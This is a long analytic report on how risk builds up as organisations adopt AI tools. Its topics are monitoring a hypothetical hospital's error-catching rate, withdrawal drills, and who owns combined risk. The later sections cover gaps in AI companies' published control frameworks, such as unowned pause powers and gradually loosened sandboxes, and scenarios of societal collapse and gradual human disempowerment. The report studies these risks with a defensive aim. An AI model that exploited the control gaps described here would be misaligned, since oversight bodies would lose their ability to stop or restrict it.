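The weight of an old result shrinks by a fifth every month. Because the average smooths out chance variation, its standard deviation is only 3 × √(0.2 / 1.8), or 1 point. The hospital can therefore set the alarm line at 87% and still keep it three standard deviations below normal. After the true rate drops to 86%, the expected average in month *t* is 86 + 4 × 0.8^*t*.

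| Months since the drop | Expected moving average | Below 87%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.20% | no |
| 2 | 88.56% | no |
| 3 | 88.05% | no |
| 4 | 87.64% | no |
| 5 | 87.31% | no |
| 6 | 87.05% | no |
| 7 | 86.84% | yes |

In practice, chance would make the alarm come a little earlier or later. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated average delays for this weight and a nearly identical limit. With monthly results, this method takes an average of 10.5 months to detect a drop of one standard deviation, while a single-month limit takes 54.6 months. For a drop of one and a half standard deviations, the delays are 5.5 and 17.9 months. The hospital's 4-point drop is between these two drops in size. The comparison is fair because both methods would give a false alarm only about once in 500 months.

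The moving average also detects a gradual decline, provided the hospital keeps comparing results with the original 90% instead of resetting the baseline to match recent months. If the true catch rate falls by half a point a month, the expected average crosses the line in the tenth month, when clinicians are catching 85%.

The single-month limit is better for detecting a sudden collapse. If the catch rate fell to 75%, that month's result would almost certainly be below 81%, while the moving average would be expected to fall only to 87%. The hospital can use both, and Lucas and Saccucci describe a combined version.

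### Switching a system off on purpose

Planted errors test how well clinicians check a tool's output. To learn whether clinicians could work without the tool, the hospital needs a withdrawal drill, in which it switches the tool off.

Software companies run similar exercises on their own systems. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to fix problems. If a service has an unnoticed dependence on one machine, the engineers find out then instead of in the middle of the night. Netflix reported that its service stayed up in September 2014, when Amazon restarted many of the servers it rented to Netflix and some did not come back.

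That is one company's account of its own success, without a comparison group. Moving work to a spare server is also easier than restoring a skill people have lost. Still, the principle of failing on purpose while help is available applies equally well to a hospital.

In a full drill, the invented clinic would go a week without the scribe and have to postpone 432 appointments. If only one of its nine clinicians works without the scribe for a day, the clinic postpones about ten. It could repeat this each month with a different, randomly chosen clinician and record how many patients each one sees, how good the notes are and how late the clinician has to stay.

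These small drills would reveal fading skills with little disruption, but they would miss problems that appear only when everyone loses the scribe at once. A clinician who loses it alone can still ask colleagues for help or borrow an old note template. The hospital would therefore occasionally need a larger drill in which everyone works without the scribe, ideally in a quiet week, with urgent patients protected and the scribe ready to be switched back on. If managers consider even that too dangerous, their reluctance is evidence that the clinic depends heavily on the scribe.

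### Measuring drift in running software

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tried to quantify the drift Rasmussen described. Part of the work concerned retries, in which a program repeats a failed request. Retries can rescue failed requests, but they add load to the system. In Krasnovsky's tests, 667 requests succeeded only on the third attempt, so allowing a third attempt brought a benefit, as the steps in Rasmussen's model usually do.

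Krasnovsky measured retries as a share of all attempts and compared this share with a limit. At one point, two test runs both had a share of 16.7% and a limit of 50%, but the share had just risen in one and fallen in the other. The current figure alone would not have shown this difference. When Krasnovsky recalculated with a limit of 20%, the margin between the share and the limit shrank from about 33 points to 3, although the software's behaviour had not changed. A monitoring system has to show managers whether the limit or the behaviour has changed.

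In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky tested how soon a moving average could detect drift. Krasnovsky gradually changed how 11 software components shared processor time in 250 runs, and paired each with a control run without the change. One version of the detector used each component's share of processor time, and the other used logarithms of the ratios between shares. The log-ratio version gives much more weight to a rise from 1% to 2%, which doubles a component's share, than to a rise from 50% to 51%.

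Both versions detected the change in all 250 runs. The log-ratio version detected it earlier in 207 runs, at the same time in 40 and later in three, with an average lead of about 50 seconds. It also gave nine false signals in the control runs, compared with six for the other version. When Krasnovsky afterwards made it strict enough to give only six, it still led by about 39 seconds.

This shows that the choice of measurement can affect how early drift becomes visible. Whether the drift was dangerous remains unknown, because Krasnovsky set the limits on retries in advance instead of finding the point at which the service would fail. Krasnovsky also did not test whether engineers could prevent a failure by acting on the earlier signal. The measurements leave out the commercial and workload pressures that cause drift in Rasmussen's model.

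### Unknown boundaries, targets and false alarms

The hospital's alarm line of 87% has the same problem. It indicates that a result is unusual, but not whether it is dangerous. Patients may already have been at too much risk when clinicians caught 90% of errors, or 80% might be safe enough if a pharmacist would catch most of the errors clinicians missed.

Some boundaries are easier to find, such as the point at which clinicians no longer have time to check. For the catch rate, the hospital could follow planted errors through a simulation of the whole process, including the pharmacist, and see how many would reach a patient. This would give a better estimate, though only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Where no estimate is possible, a steady decline is still a good reason to investigate.

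Indicators also lose their value when people work toward the number itself. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores on planted images, which gives officers a reason to memorise the images. A clinician under similar pressure might flag every doubtful sentence, which would raise the catch rate but waste colleagues' time. The hospital should therefore count false alarms too. It can also replace the planted errors regularly and keep individual scores out of pay decisions.

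Managers can also distort indicators. When managers at the Bhopal plant switched off the refrigeration unit that kept its chemical cool, they also raised the temperature that triggered the alarm. A software company could similarly reduce the number of open exceptions by making them permanent rules. An auditor would have to check for changes in the limits and definitions as well as the results.

False alarms become a problem as a hospital adds indicators. If each indicator gives a false alarm once in 500 months, a hospital with 20 independent indicators can expect one about every two years. With 600, as NASA had, it would get more than one a month. Staff who suspended a tool at every alarm would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, as clinicians already do with trivial drug warnings.

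The hospital can limit the damage from false alarms by testing again before it changes anything. After an alarm, it could plant 400 extra errors, enough to distinguish a true catch rate of 90% from one of 86% about nine times in ten. It would suspend a tool or reduce the workload only if the second result was also low. The second test takes more of the clinicians' time and delays the response, so it suits a slow decline better than an immediate danger.

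An indicator that never sounds an alarm is also hard to interpret, because the safety margin may be wide or the indicator may be useless. Before deleting a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, a company could test it by staging the problem it is meant to detect. Similarly, the hospital could enter seven months of invented results at 86% into a copy of its chart, then check that the alarm sounds and reaches someone with the authority to act.

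## Ownership: who answers for a risk that no single team created

An alarm about a falling catch rate is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In the invented hospital, each of the six tools has someone who approved it and someone who uses it, but nobody is responsible for the total amount of checking. Before the hospital can give someone that responsibility, it has to decide what the job involves, because "ownership" can mean several things.

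### Four meanings of ownership

A person can own a risk by doing the work that controls it, by having the authority to change it, by answering for the result, or by being legally liable. An electrician who works alone owns the risks of the job in all four ways. In the hospital, these responsibilities are split. A clinician checks the discharge summary, the review committee can suspend the tool that wrote it, the chief executive has to explain a death to the board, and the hospital itself would probably pay the compensation.

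Much of this separation is sensible, since a chief executive cannot check every summary. It causes trouble when the person who answers for a result lacks the authority to change it, or when someone with that authority never has to answer for the result. A risk owner must know about the risk, have the power to reduce it and answer for it, but can delegate the work. Legal liability depends on courts and contracts, and may fall on someone who could have done little about the risk, or on nobody.

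After the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the operator paid compensation, but nobody was held criminally liable. The company's manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because English law let a jury convict a company only if one of its senior people was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not combine several people's smaller faults. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and a jury can now consider how a company's senior managers organised its work.

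### Many hands and the nearest operator

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for all of it. Sometimes someone made a bad decision, but outsiders cannot trace it through the organisation. Better records would solve that problem, but they would not be enough in the six-tool hospital, where an investigator with perfect records would find a poor review procedure and nobody whose job it was to improve it.

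Even when no single team created a risk, someone still tends to get the blame for the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest the machine to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame protects the technology, and the people who designed and managed it, from closer scrutiny.

Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. The operators had made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

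Elish's more recent example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation.

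Elish examines a few famous accidents and how people explained them, so we can't tell from this work how often operators take more than their share of the blame. Operators can also deserve some of it, as they seem to in both cases. Still, the clinician who signs a faulty discharge summary is badly exposed to blame, because their name is on the document and the decision to add a fourth tool is in the minutes of an old meeting.

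### A test for a real owner

To own the combined risk of several AI tools, a person or body needs:

- a view of all the deployments together, because a review of one tool at a time misses the total amount of checking;
- the power to stop or reverse any of them, including tools that have run for years, because the best response to a sixth tool may be to retire the second;
- a budget for measurements, withdrawal drills and extra staff, and enough time to do the job;
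- independence from those who gain when the organisation adopts more AI, which Boeing employees who approved their own company's work for the FAA did not fully have.

An owner who sees the problem but has no power can only warn others about it. One who has power but no money can refuse a tool but cannot pay for the checks that would make it safe. An owner has little real power to stop a tool that the organisation cannot work without.

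This test comes from how earlier cases went wrong. An owner who fails it will struggle to make good decisions, though passing it doesn't guarantee them.

### How existing roles compare

| Role | Sees all deployments | Can stop one | Has a budget | Independent of adoption | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive (US airlines) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Combined risk |
| Clinical safety officer (NHS in England) | Only if a full register exists | Often has to persuade managers | Little time | Partly | Single systems |
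| Model risk reviewers (US banks) | Yes, except generative and agentic AI | Should have the influence | The bank decides | Yes | Combined risk |
| Deployer's oversight staff (EU AI Act) | Not required | Yes, for a dangerous system | "Necessary support" | Not required | Single systems |
| Provider (EU AI Act) | No | Its own system | Its own | No | One system and its interactions |
| Chief AI officer (US federal agencies) | Mostly, through an inventory | Partly, for high-impact uses | Varies | No | Mainly single systems |

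The accountable executive has the most power. American rules on aviation safety management require each airline to name one. This person has final authority over the airline's operations, controls their funding and staffing, and remains responsible for safety even after delegating the work, so a combined risk always has an owner. But the executive also runs the business and gains from the same efficiency that causes drift. The rules also call for a risk analysis mainly when an airline adds or changes a system or finds a new hazard, so the airline can still analyse one change at a time.

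England's clinical safety officers are closer to specialist owners. They are clinicians trained in digital safety who assess each product as their own organisation uses it, under the DCB0160 standard. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. "Top management" remains accountable overall.

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital products, with and without AI. Among the organisations that answered every question, 70% of deployments had no documented assurance under either clinical safety standard. Some organisations said they had no central register of clinical systems, so an officer there would have had no list of deployments to work from.

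The organisations disagreed about what to count, with one hospital trust reporting 3 products and another 1,115. A missing document also does not prove that a product is dangerous, but old systems with no known problems can still have serious ones. Oskrochi and colleagues cite England's breast screening programme, where incompatible computer systems and a failed safeguard affected 122,000 women. Nine years passed before anyone discovered the fault or acted on it.

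The officers also have very little time. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes a follow-up by the same researchers, which found that trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent officers. At the first study's average of 107 deployments per trust, each full-time officer would cover about 82 and have less than three working days a year for each. Eleven organisations had added the role to the job of a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who may have the standing to stop a deployment but has the least time to examine one.

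NHS England has consulted on revising both standards. Its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all the focus groups that discussed the standards in 2025 found important gaps, including in AI governance and complex interactions between systems. NHS organisations currently have a duty to "have regard to" the standards, and future versions are likely to carry a stronger duty to comply.

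American bank supervisors address combined risk more directly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaces guidance from 2011. It advises banks to assess the risk from their models "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk includes risk from interactions between models, from shared assumptions, data or methods, and from anything else that could affect several models at once. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made.

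Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from this guidance, and the guidance does not name one person as owner of the aggregate risk. It also lets a bank do little more than monitor a model it judges immaterial. Each of the hospital's tools might look immaterial on its own. Most importantly, the Federal Reserve excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for these. The clearest official account of combined model risk therefore does not apply to AI coding agents or drafting tools.

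The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and "necessary support", to monitor how it works, and to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These duties apply to each system separately. If all six of the hospital's tools counted as high-risk, the hospital could assign the same busy clinician to oversee every one. A regulator might reply that a clinician who has 45 minutes to do 72 minutes of checking lacks the necessary support. The wording allows that argument, but it does not explicitly require the hospital to add up the checking time across its tools.

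The Act makes providers responsible for examining how AI systems work in combination. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, their monitoring after sale should, where relevant, include an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems, devices and software. The scribe's vendor could study what happens when a discharge tool reads the scribe's notes, but it cannot easily see how many other tools the same clinicians have to check. The hospital can find this out, but it has no explicit duty to do so.

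These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amendment, in effect since 27 July 2026, that postponed them. According to the law firm VdA, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in products.

Chief AI officers are hard to judge as a group because a company can define the job however it likes. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office defines it for American federal agencies. Agencies compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses, so the officer can see most of them together, and the officer can waive required safety practices for a particular high-impact use. But the officer is also supposed to promote AI (a White House summary of the policy called these officials "change agents and AI advocates"), and so has a reason to approve the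 next tool.

### Missing owners in published AI safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe how they control their own systems. Carlucci and colleagues examined these frameworks to see who is responsible for what. They used STECA, a method that looks for gaps in an early description of a system. They described a generic AI company by combining frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports, technical documents and laws, then listed who performs each control action, on what, and with what feedback.

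The combined description gave plenty of detail about monitoring and code review, but much less about who sets policy. Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the AI may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI, and producing quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI when confidence in it drops;
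- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the assessments and the incident reports, so an outsider could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

Another four controls had a named enforcer but no named author of the rules. These were access controls, lists of permitted commands, tests that flag changes to security-relevant code, and sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. A sandbox can enforce its settings perfectly while staff loosen them one exception at a time. Unless someone is responsible for the settings as a whole, it is no one's job to notice how much they have been loosened overall.

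Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named safety officer can expand a deployment, by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, while nobody has matching authority to scale one back. But their list of control actions also lets the officer restrict the scope of deployment when making scaling decisions. The gap is clearer for a model already in use, because the documents include a power to pause or restrict it if confidence drops but do not name anyone who holds that power.

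These gaps are in published documents, so every one of these jobs may have an owner inside the companies. But the method could also understate the gaps. The researchers combined several companies' documents to describe one generic company, so a job counts as owned even if only one company names an owner. A single company's framework could leave out more than the combined description does. Companies could fill many of the gaps by publishing job titles, without revealing how their security works.

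### An owner for the six tools

Most of the obvious candidates to own this risk in the hypothetical hospital fail the test. The operations manager has to keep patients moving and gains from every tool that promises to save time. The head of information technology chose several of the tools. The review committee can suspend a tool but has no money for extra staff, and each vendor sees only its own product. The chief executive has the necessary powers but little time, and wants the savings.

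The medical director is a better choice if the hospital judges the director mainly on patient safety and gives them a budget. The hospital could then divide the responsibilities as follows.

| Person | Work | Authority | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Checks AI outputs | Can reject an output or report a lack of time | Using the available time properly |
| Operations manager | Times the checking and plans shifts | Can protect time for checking | Accurate figures |
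| Clinical safety officer | Keeps the list of tools and the running total | Can pause a tool for a week | Warning the medical director promptly |
| Medical director | Reviews the total before each new tool or major update | Can refuse, suspend or retire any tool, or pay for more checking | The combined risk |
| Chief executive | Sets the budget | Can overrule the medical director by writing to the board | Any decision to overrule |

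The safety officer can start the running total from documents the hospital has a right to request. According to NHS guidance, a manufacturer's safety case report lists any risk controls it transfers to the organisation using the product. If six vendors each rely on a clinician to check the output, the six reports together show how much checking the vendors have passed to the same people.

A shortage of checking time costs much less to fix if someone owns the problem when the fourth tool arrives than if an owner is appointed after the sixth. Suppose clinicians work 100 shifts a day. With four tools, they are 3 minutes short per shift, or 5 hours a day in total, which one extra clinician could cover. With six tools, they are 27 minutes short per shift, or 45 hours a day, which would take six extra clinicians working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing but checking. The medical director could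 pay for them, retire three tools, or ask for evidence that the tools save enough time to make up the difference.

This arrangement also protects the clinician who signs a faulty discharge summary. The clinician answers for not reading it only if the hospital had left enough time to do so; otherwise, the medical director answers. The patient would probably still sue the hospital, because its internal division of responsibilities does not settle who is legally liable.

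A hospital could instead name the safety officer as owner but give them no budget and no power to stop anything. After an accident, the officer would take the blame for other people's decisions, so the moral crumple zone would only have moved up one level.

### One owner or several

The people who use a tool usually understand it best, which is a good reason to share ownership. A radiologist will spot a change in the image reader sooner than a medical director. But shared ownership works badly for anything that falls between teams' responsibilities, as at the steelworks Leplat described, where two departments each waited for the other to repair a signal.

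A central owner can become a bottleneck. Suppose the hospital considers 60 new tools and updates a year and each central review takes ten working days. One reviewer with 220 working days can handle 22, so 38 are still waiting at the end of the first year. Staff may then start using tools without telling anyone, and the owner no longer knows everything the hospital uses.

The hospital can avoid this by leaving most reviews to the teams. The central owner would review only changes that add checking time, rely on a supplier that other tools already use, or send output to another tool. If 12 of the 60 changes meet any of these conditions, the reviews take 120 days. Many people in NHS England's focus groups also wanted requirements that vary with risk. But the hospital should sort changes by what they share with other tools, as well as by how dangerous each looks alone. Otherwise a series of low-risk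 tools could use up all the clinicians' time without the central owner reviewing any of them.

The other common objection is that a central office will produce paperwork and little else. Oskrochi and colleagues describe organisations that lightly edited a template to make their safety case, or copied another organisation's without adapting it. An owner with a full set of documents may therefore have changed nothing. The board could check whether the owner has delayed, altered or reversed any decisions. Much as a hospital plants errors to test its clinicians, the board could also submit a mock proposal for a tool that would take the total over the limit and see whether the owner refuses it.

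The hospital therefore needs each team to be responsible for its own tools and one person to be responsible for what the tools share. That person can still be wrong, for instance by relying on an old figure of 45 spare minutes. Clinicians should be able to report a lack of time directly to the board, so that this person's mistake does not mislead the whole hospital.

### Risks that cross organisations

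Even a good owner inside the hospital cannot see what other hospitals are doing. Suppose ten hospitals each plan to borrow staff from a neighbour if their AI scribe fails. Each plan works if only one hospital loses its scribe, but if all ten scribes run on the same model, they may fail together and leave no neighbour with staff to lend. Only the supplier or a regulator is likely to know that the ten plans depend on one another.

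Individual hospitals may also lack the means to deal with a problem they all share. According to Healthcare Management's *Hospital trusts shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*, England's health safety investigators found that responsibility for managing the risks of electronic prescribing systems had largely fallen to individual trusts, many of which lacked the resources or skills. The investigators called for a national safety framework and national ways of checking the systems.

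Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and report it to the authorities. European supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on and could not easily replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

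A lead overseer can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them, recommend changes, and penalise those that refuse to cooperate with its inquiries. It can see across the whole industry, is funded by fees from the suppliers, and has no stake in selling their services. But it cannot order a supplier to follow its recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. If the firms cannot work without the supplier, that order could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. In Britain, regulators can give orders directly to a supplier, but only after the Treasury has designated it as critical.

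Without official oversight, nobody would be examining a critical supplier on behalf of all its customers. Oversight might make the supplier look safer and attract still more customers, but the supplier would be just as critical without it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues argue that this threshold could miss smaller systems that many important services rely on. They also argue that financial research on systemic risk has focused on interactions rather than on the properties of single components. A small model that writes notes in half of a country's hospitals might fall below the threshold, even though its failure would disrupt far more care than the failure of a larger model with few users.

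A health regulator could start by copying the financial register, before anyone settles how much power the regulator should have over suppliers. Each hospital would report which model and data centre each important tool relies on. Hospitals would need contracts that require vendors to disclose this, since a list of six vendors would not show that all six use the same model.

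## From one organisation to a catastrophe: does the argument scale?

A regulator could use a national register to see how many hospitals rely on the same AI model. Some researchers worry about a much larger version of the problem, in which a whole society comes to depend on AI and loses something it cannot get back. This would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of what humanity could achieve. A disaster that killed millions would not count if the survivors could eventually rebuild, so anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe has to explain why recovery would be impossible.

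### Collapse and disempowerment

Much of the writing on existential risk from AI concerns a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue its own goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

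Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

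Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over economies and governments without any trigger, sudden jump in AI's abilities or AI that seeks power. They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do the work, that need shrinks. A government has less reason to listen to its citizens if it lives on taxes from AI companies, and less reason to fear them if its security forces are automated.

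People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The services people depend on stop working in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in a gradual disempowerment they could work better than ever while people lose control over them. Emergency generators would help after a blackout, but they would not restore citizens' influence over the government.

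Other writers use these terms more loosely. For *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), accumulative risk is any risk that builds up through repeated, everyday use of AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's terms but illustrates it with the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two accounts do share most of an argument:

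1. Companies and governments keep adopting AI because each step pays.
2. These steps leave society less able to recover when something goes wrong.
3. Losses in one sector make losses in other sectors worse.
4. People try to correct the problem too late.
5. A shock that society could once have survived therefore does permanent damage.

Kulveit and colleagues would change the ending, since on their account the loss of influence can become permanent without any shock.

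### Whether adoption would continue

Competition is the main reason to expect the argument to scale. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not, and that countries face similar pressure from rivals. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. If students stop training as translators, for example, translators become scarce and their customers have to use AI.

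Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s included attacks on threshing machines. More recently, unions in the creative industries have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow, partly because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

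He also acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with advanced AI might predict and suppress protests before they had any effect. But Jedlička is right that neither scenario explains in much detail how politics would respond. He goes too far in claiming that they include only feedback that worsens the danger, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for partial recoveries.

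The treaty that protected the ozone layer is a better example of a successful reversal. As Chin recounts, scientists proposed in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners might be destroying atmospheric ozone. No single refrigerator did noticeable harm and every buyer benefited, yet governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. Competition does not make continued adoption inevitable. However, manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that did the same job, and scientists could measure the ozone. A company that gave up AI might have to rehire hundreds of people, a much greater sacrifice than changing a refrigerant.

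### Whether AI weakens or strengthens recovery

Farming could lose its fallback capacity as the clinic did. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which covers AI's systemic environmental risks, warns that a failure could spread quickly through a food system that relies on AI for irrigation or pest control, and that AI can displace the local knowledge communities need to cope with such failures.

But AI can also help societies recover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of possible failures, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that AI can help essential services detect problems and respond to them. A country with good AI might repair its power grid after a storm much faster than one without it.

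Both claims can be true, because resilience is always resilience to a particular threat, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out. An AI system that reroutes electricity makes a country safer from storms. But if the system itself fails, the engineers who used to reroute electricity by hand may already have retired. To know whether AI has weakened recovery overall, researchers would have to compare its effects on different kinds of shock.

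### Whether losses would spread

Kulveit and colleagues give an example in which solving one problem makes another worse. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from poverty, but it would also make them dependent on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. This could happen without any technical connection between AI systems.

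Physical failures can spread too. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 study by Buldyrev and colleagues, which showed that networks can be more fragile when they depend on one another. They caution that the result applies to particular mathematical models, and that spare parts, other suppliers or independent operators can stop real cascades.

Differences between countries may also limit the damage. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. Competing AI suppliers could preserve alternatives too, but those alternatives would be less reliable if the suppliers' models make the same mistakes.

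Kulveit and colleagues reply that cautious countries may fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in places where people have the least influence. This is a serious problem for a country that rejects AI altogether. But a country could use AI widely and still pay to keep trained staff and manual backups, which would cost much less than rejecting AI.

Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as the precedent for gradual loss of control. One large sell order set off selling by automated trading programs, and in under half an hour American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded. Automated trading had taken years to spread, so the crash shows how gradual adoption can lead to a sudden failure. But because the market recovered quickly, the crash is poor evidence that such failures become permanent.

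### Whether correction would come too late

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have already given up authority. The usual economic signals could also mislead them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI has taken over every task. Workers and politicians who judged automation by wages would see good news for years before the collapse.

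Even people who see the danger may have lost the power or the motive to act. *Position* (2026) urges governments to pass a "token tax" on AI while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence can also make a shutdown very costly.

Institutions do sometimes learn in time, as the safety record of airlines shows. Some useful measurements already exist. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of the American economy for over a century, so a long decline would be easy to see. They also suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. But a rise in that fraction would be hard to interpret, because executives might be getting better advice or losing control of their companies. For many of these systems, researchers have no outside standard for judging how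 well they serve people.

Other researchers have studied how individuals could lose control to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment, which can occur when an AI distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses mathematically how a person could lose control to an AI adviser. This work could help researchers define and measure disempowerment. But evidence about individual users does not show that a society is losing control, because that also depends on elections, markets and competition between states.

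### What would make the damage permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who claims an existential risk must describe "a credible pathway to a specified permanent endpoint". They consider three endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster does not show that it could cause any of these. Showing that a society would not recover by some date is not enough either, because the society might recover later.

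A country can lose most of its experts in a skill and still recover, though it may take decades. Suppose a country needs 1,000 engineers who can run its power grid without AI, and only 100 are left after a disaster. If training increases their number by 10% a year, the country will have 1,000 again in about 24 years. If only 10 are left, it will take about 48 years. Those decades would be dreadful, but the loss would be permanent only if something stopped the training for good. For example, the country might lose every engineer and every manual with no help available from abroad, or be too poor and violent ever to run a training school again.

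Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread globally, but most economies recovered from it within a few years. Connections between countries also helped, since vaccines developed in a few of them protected people in many others. Her reply is therefore much stronger support for the claim that losses spread than for the claim that they last. She leaves simulations that might test the hypothesis to future work.

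Kulveit and colleagues better explain why a loss of control might be permanent. People could keep all their skills and still be unable to regain control, because those in power, human or AI, would no longer need their cooperation. Earlier tyrannies needed soldiers who might refuse orders and workers who might strike, but a state that had automated both roles could ignore its citizens indefinitely.

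Their closest real example is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes, and is often less responsive to its people. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one despite earning enormous sums from it, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income if they are in place first. Even the most oil-dependent states still need human soldiers and officials, so history has no example of a government that needs almost nobody.

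Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two routes to a permanent loss with a formula:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

*Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints if an AI-related catastrophe occurs. Kasirzadeh's scenario belongs to the first part of the sum, and gradual disempowerment mostly to the last. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, *Q* is 95%, and the chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe is 1%. The total is then 0.5% + 1%, or 1.5%. If better emergency planning raised *Q* to 99%, the total would fall only to 1.1%, because the planning would not address gradual disempowerment.

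Those figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki supply no real ones. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50%, but this is his personal judgement and isn't based on accident statistics. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend first measuring narrower quantities, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to stop it, and how often they then stop it. They warn that people could not infer *Q* directly from recovery rates after local incidents, because a worldwide disaster could destroy the outside help on which local recovery depends.

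### What carries over from safety science

Research on drift explains the early steps of the argument well. Rasmussen's pressures toward lower cost and less effort act on governments as well as hospitals, and separate decisions can use up a country's spare capacity as they used up the clinicians' time. Officials can also rely on outdated information, as the hospital's manager did. Chin recommends STPA for risks that involve feedback and cascades. Barrett and colleagues' work on loss of control would need to be extended to cover institutions.

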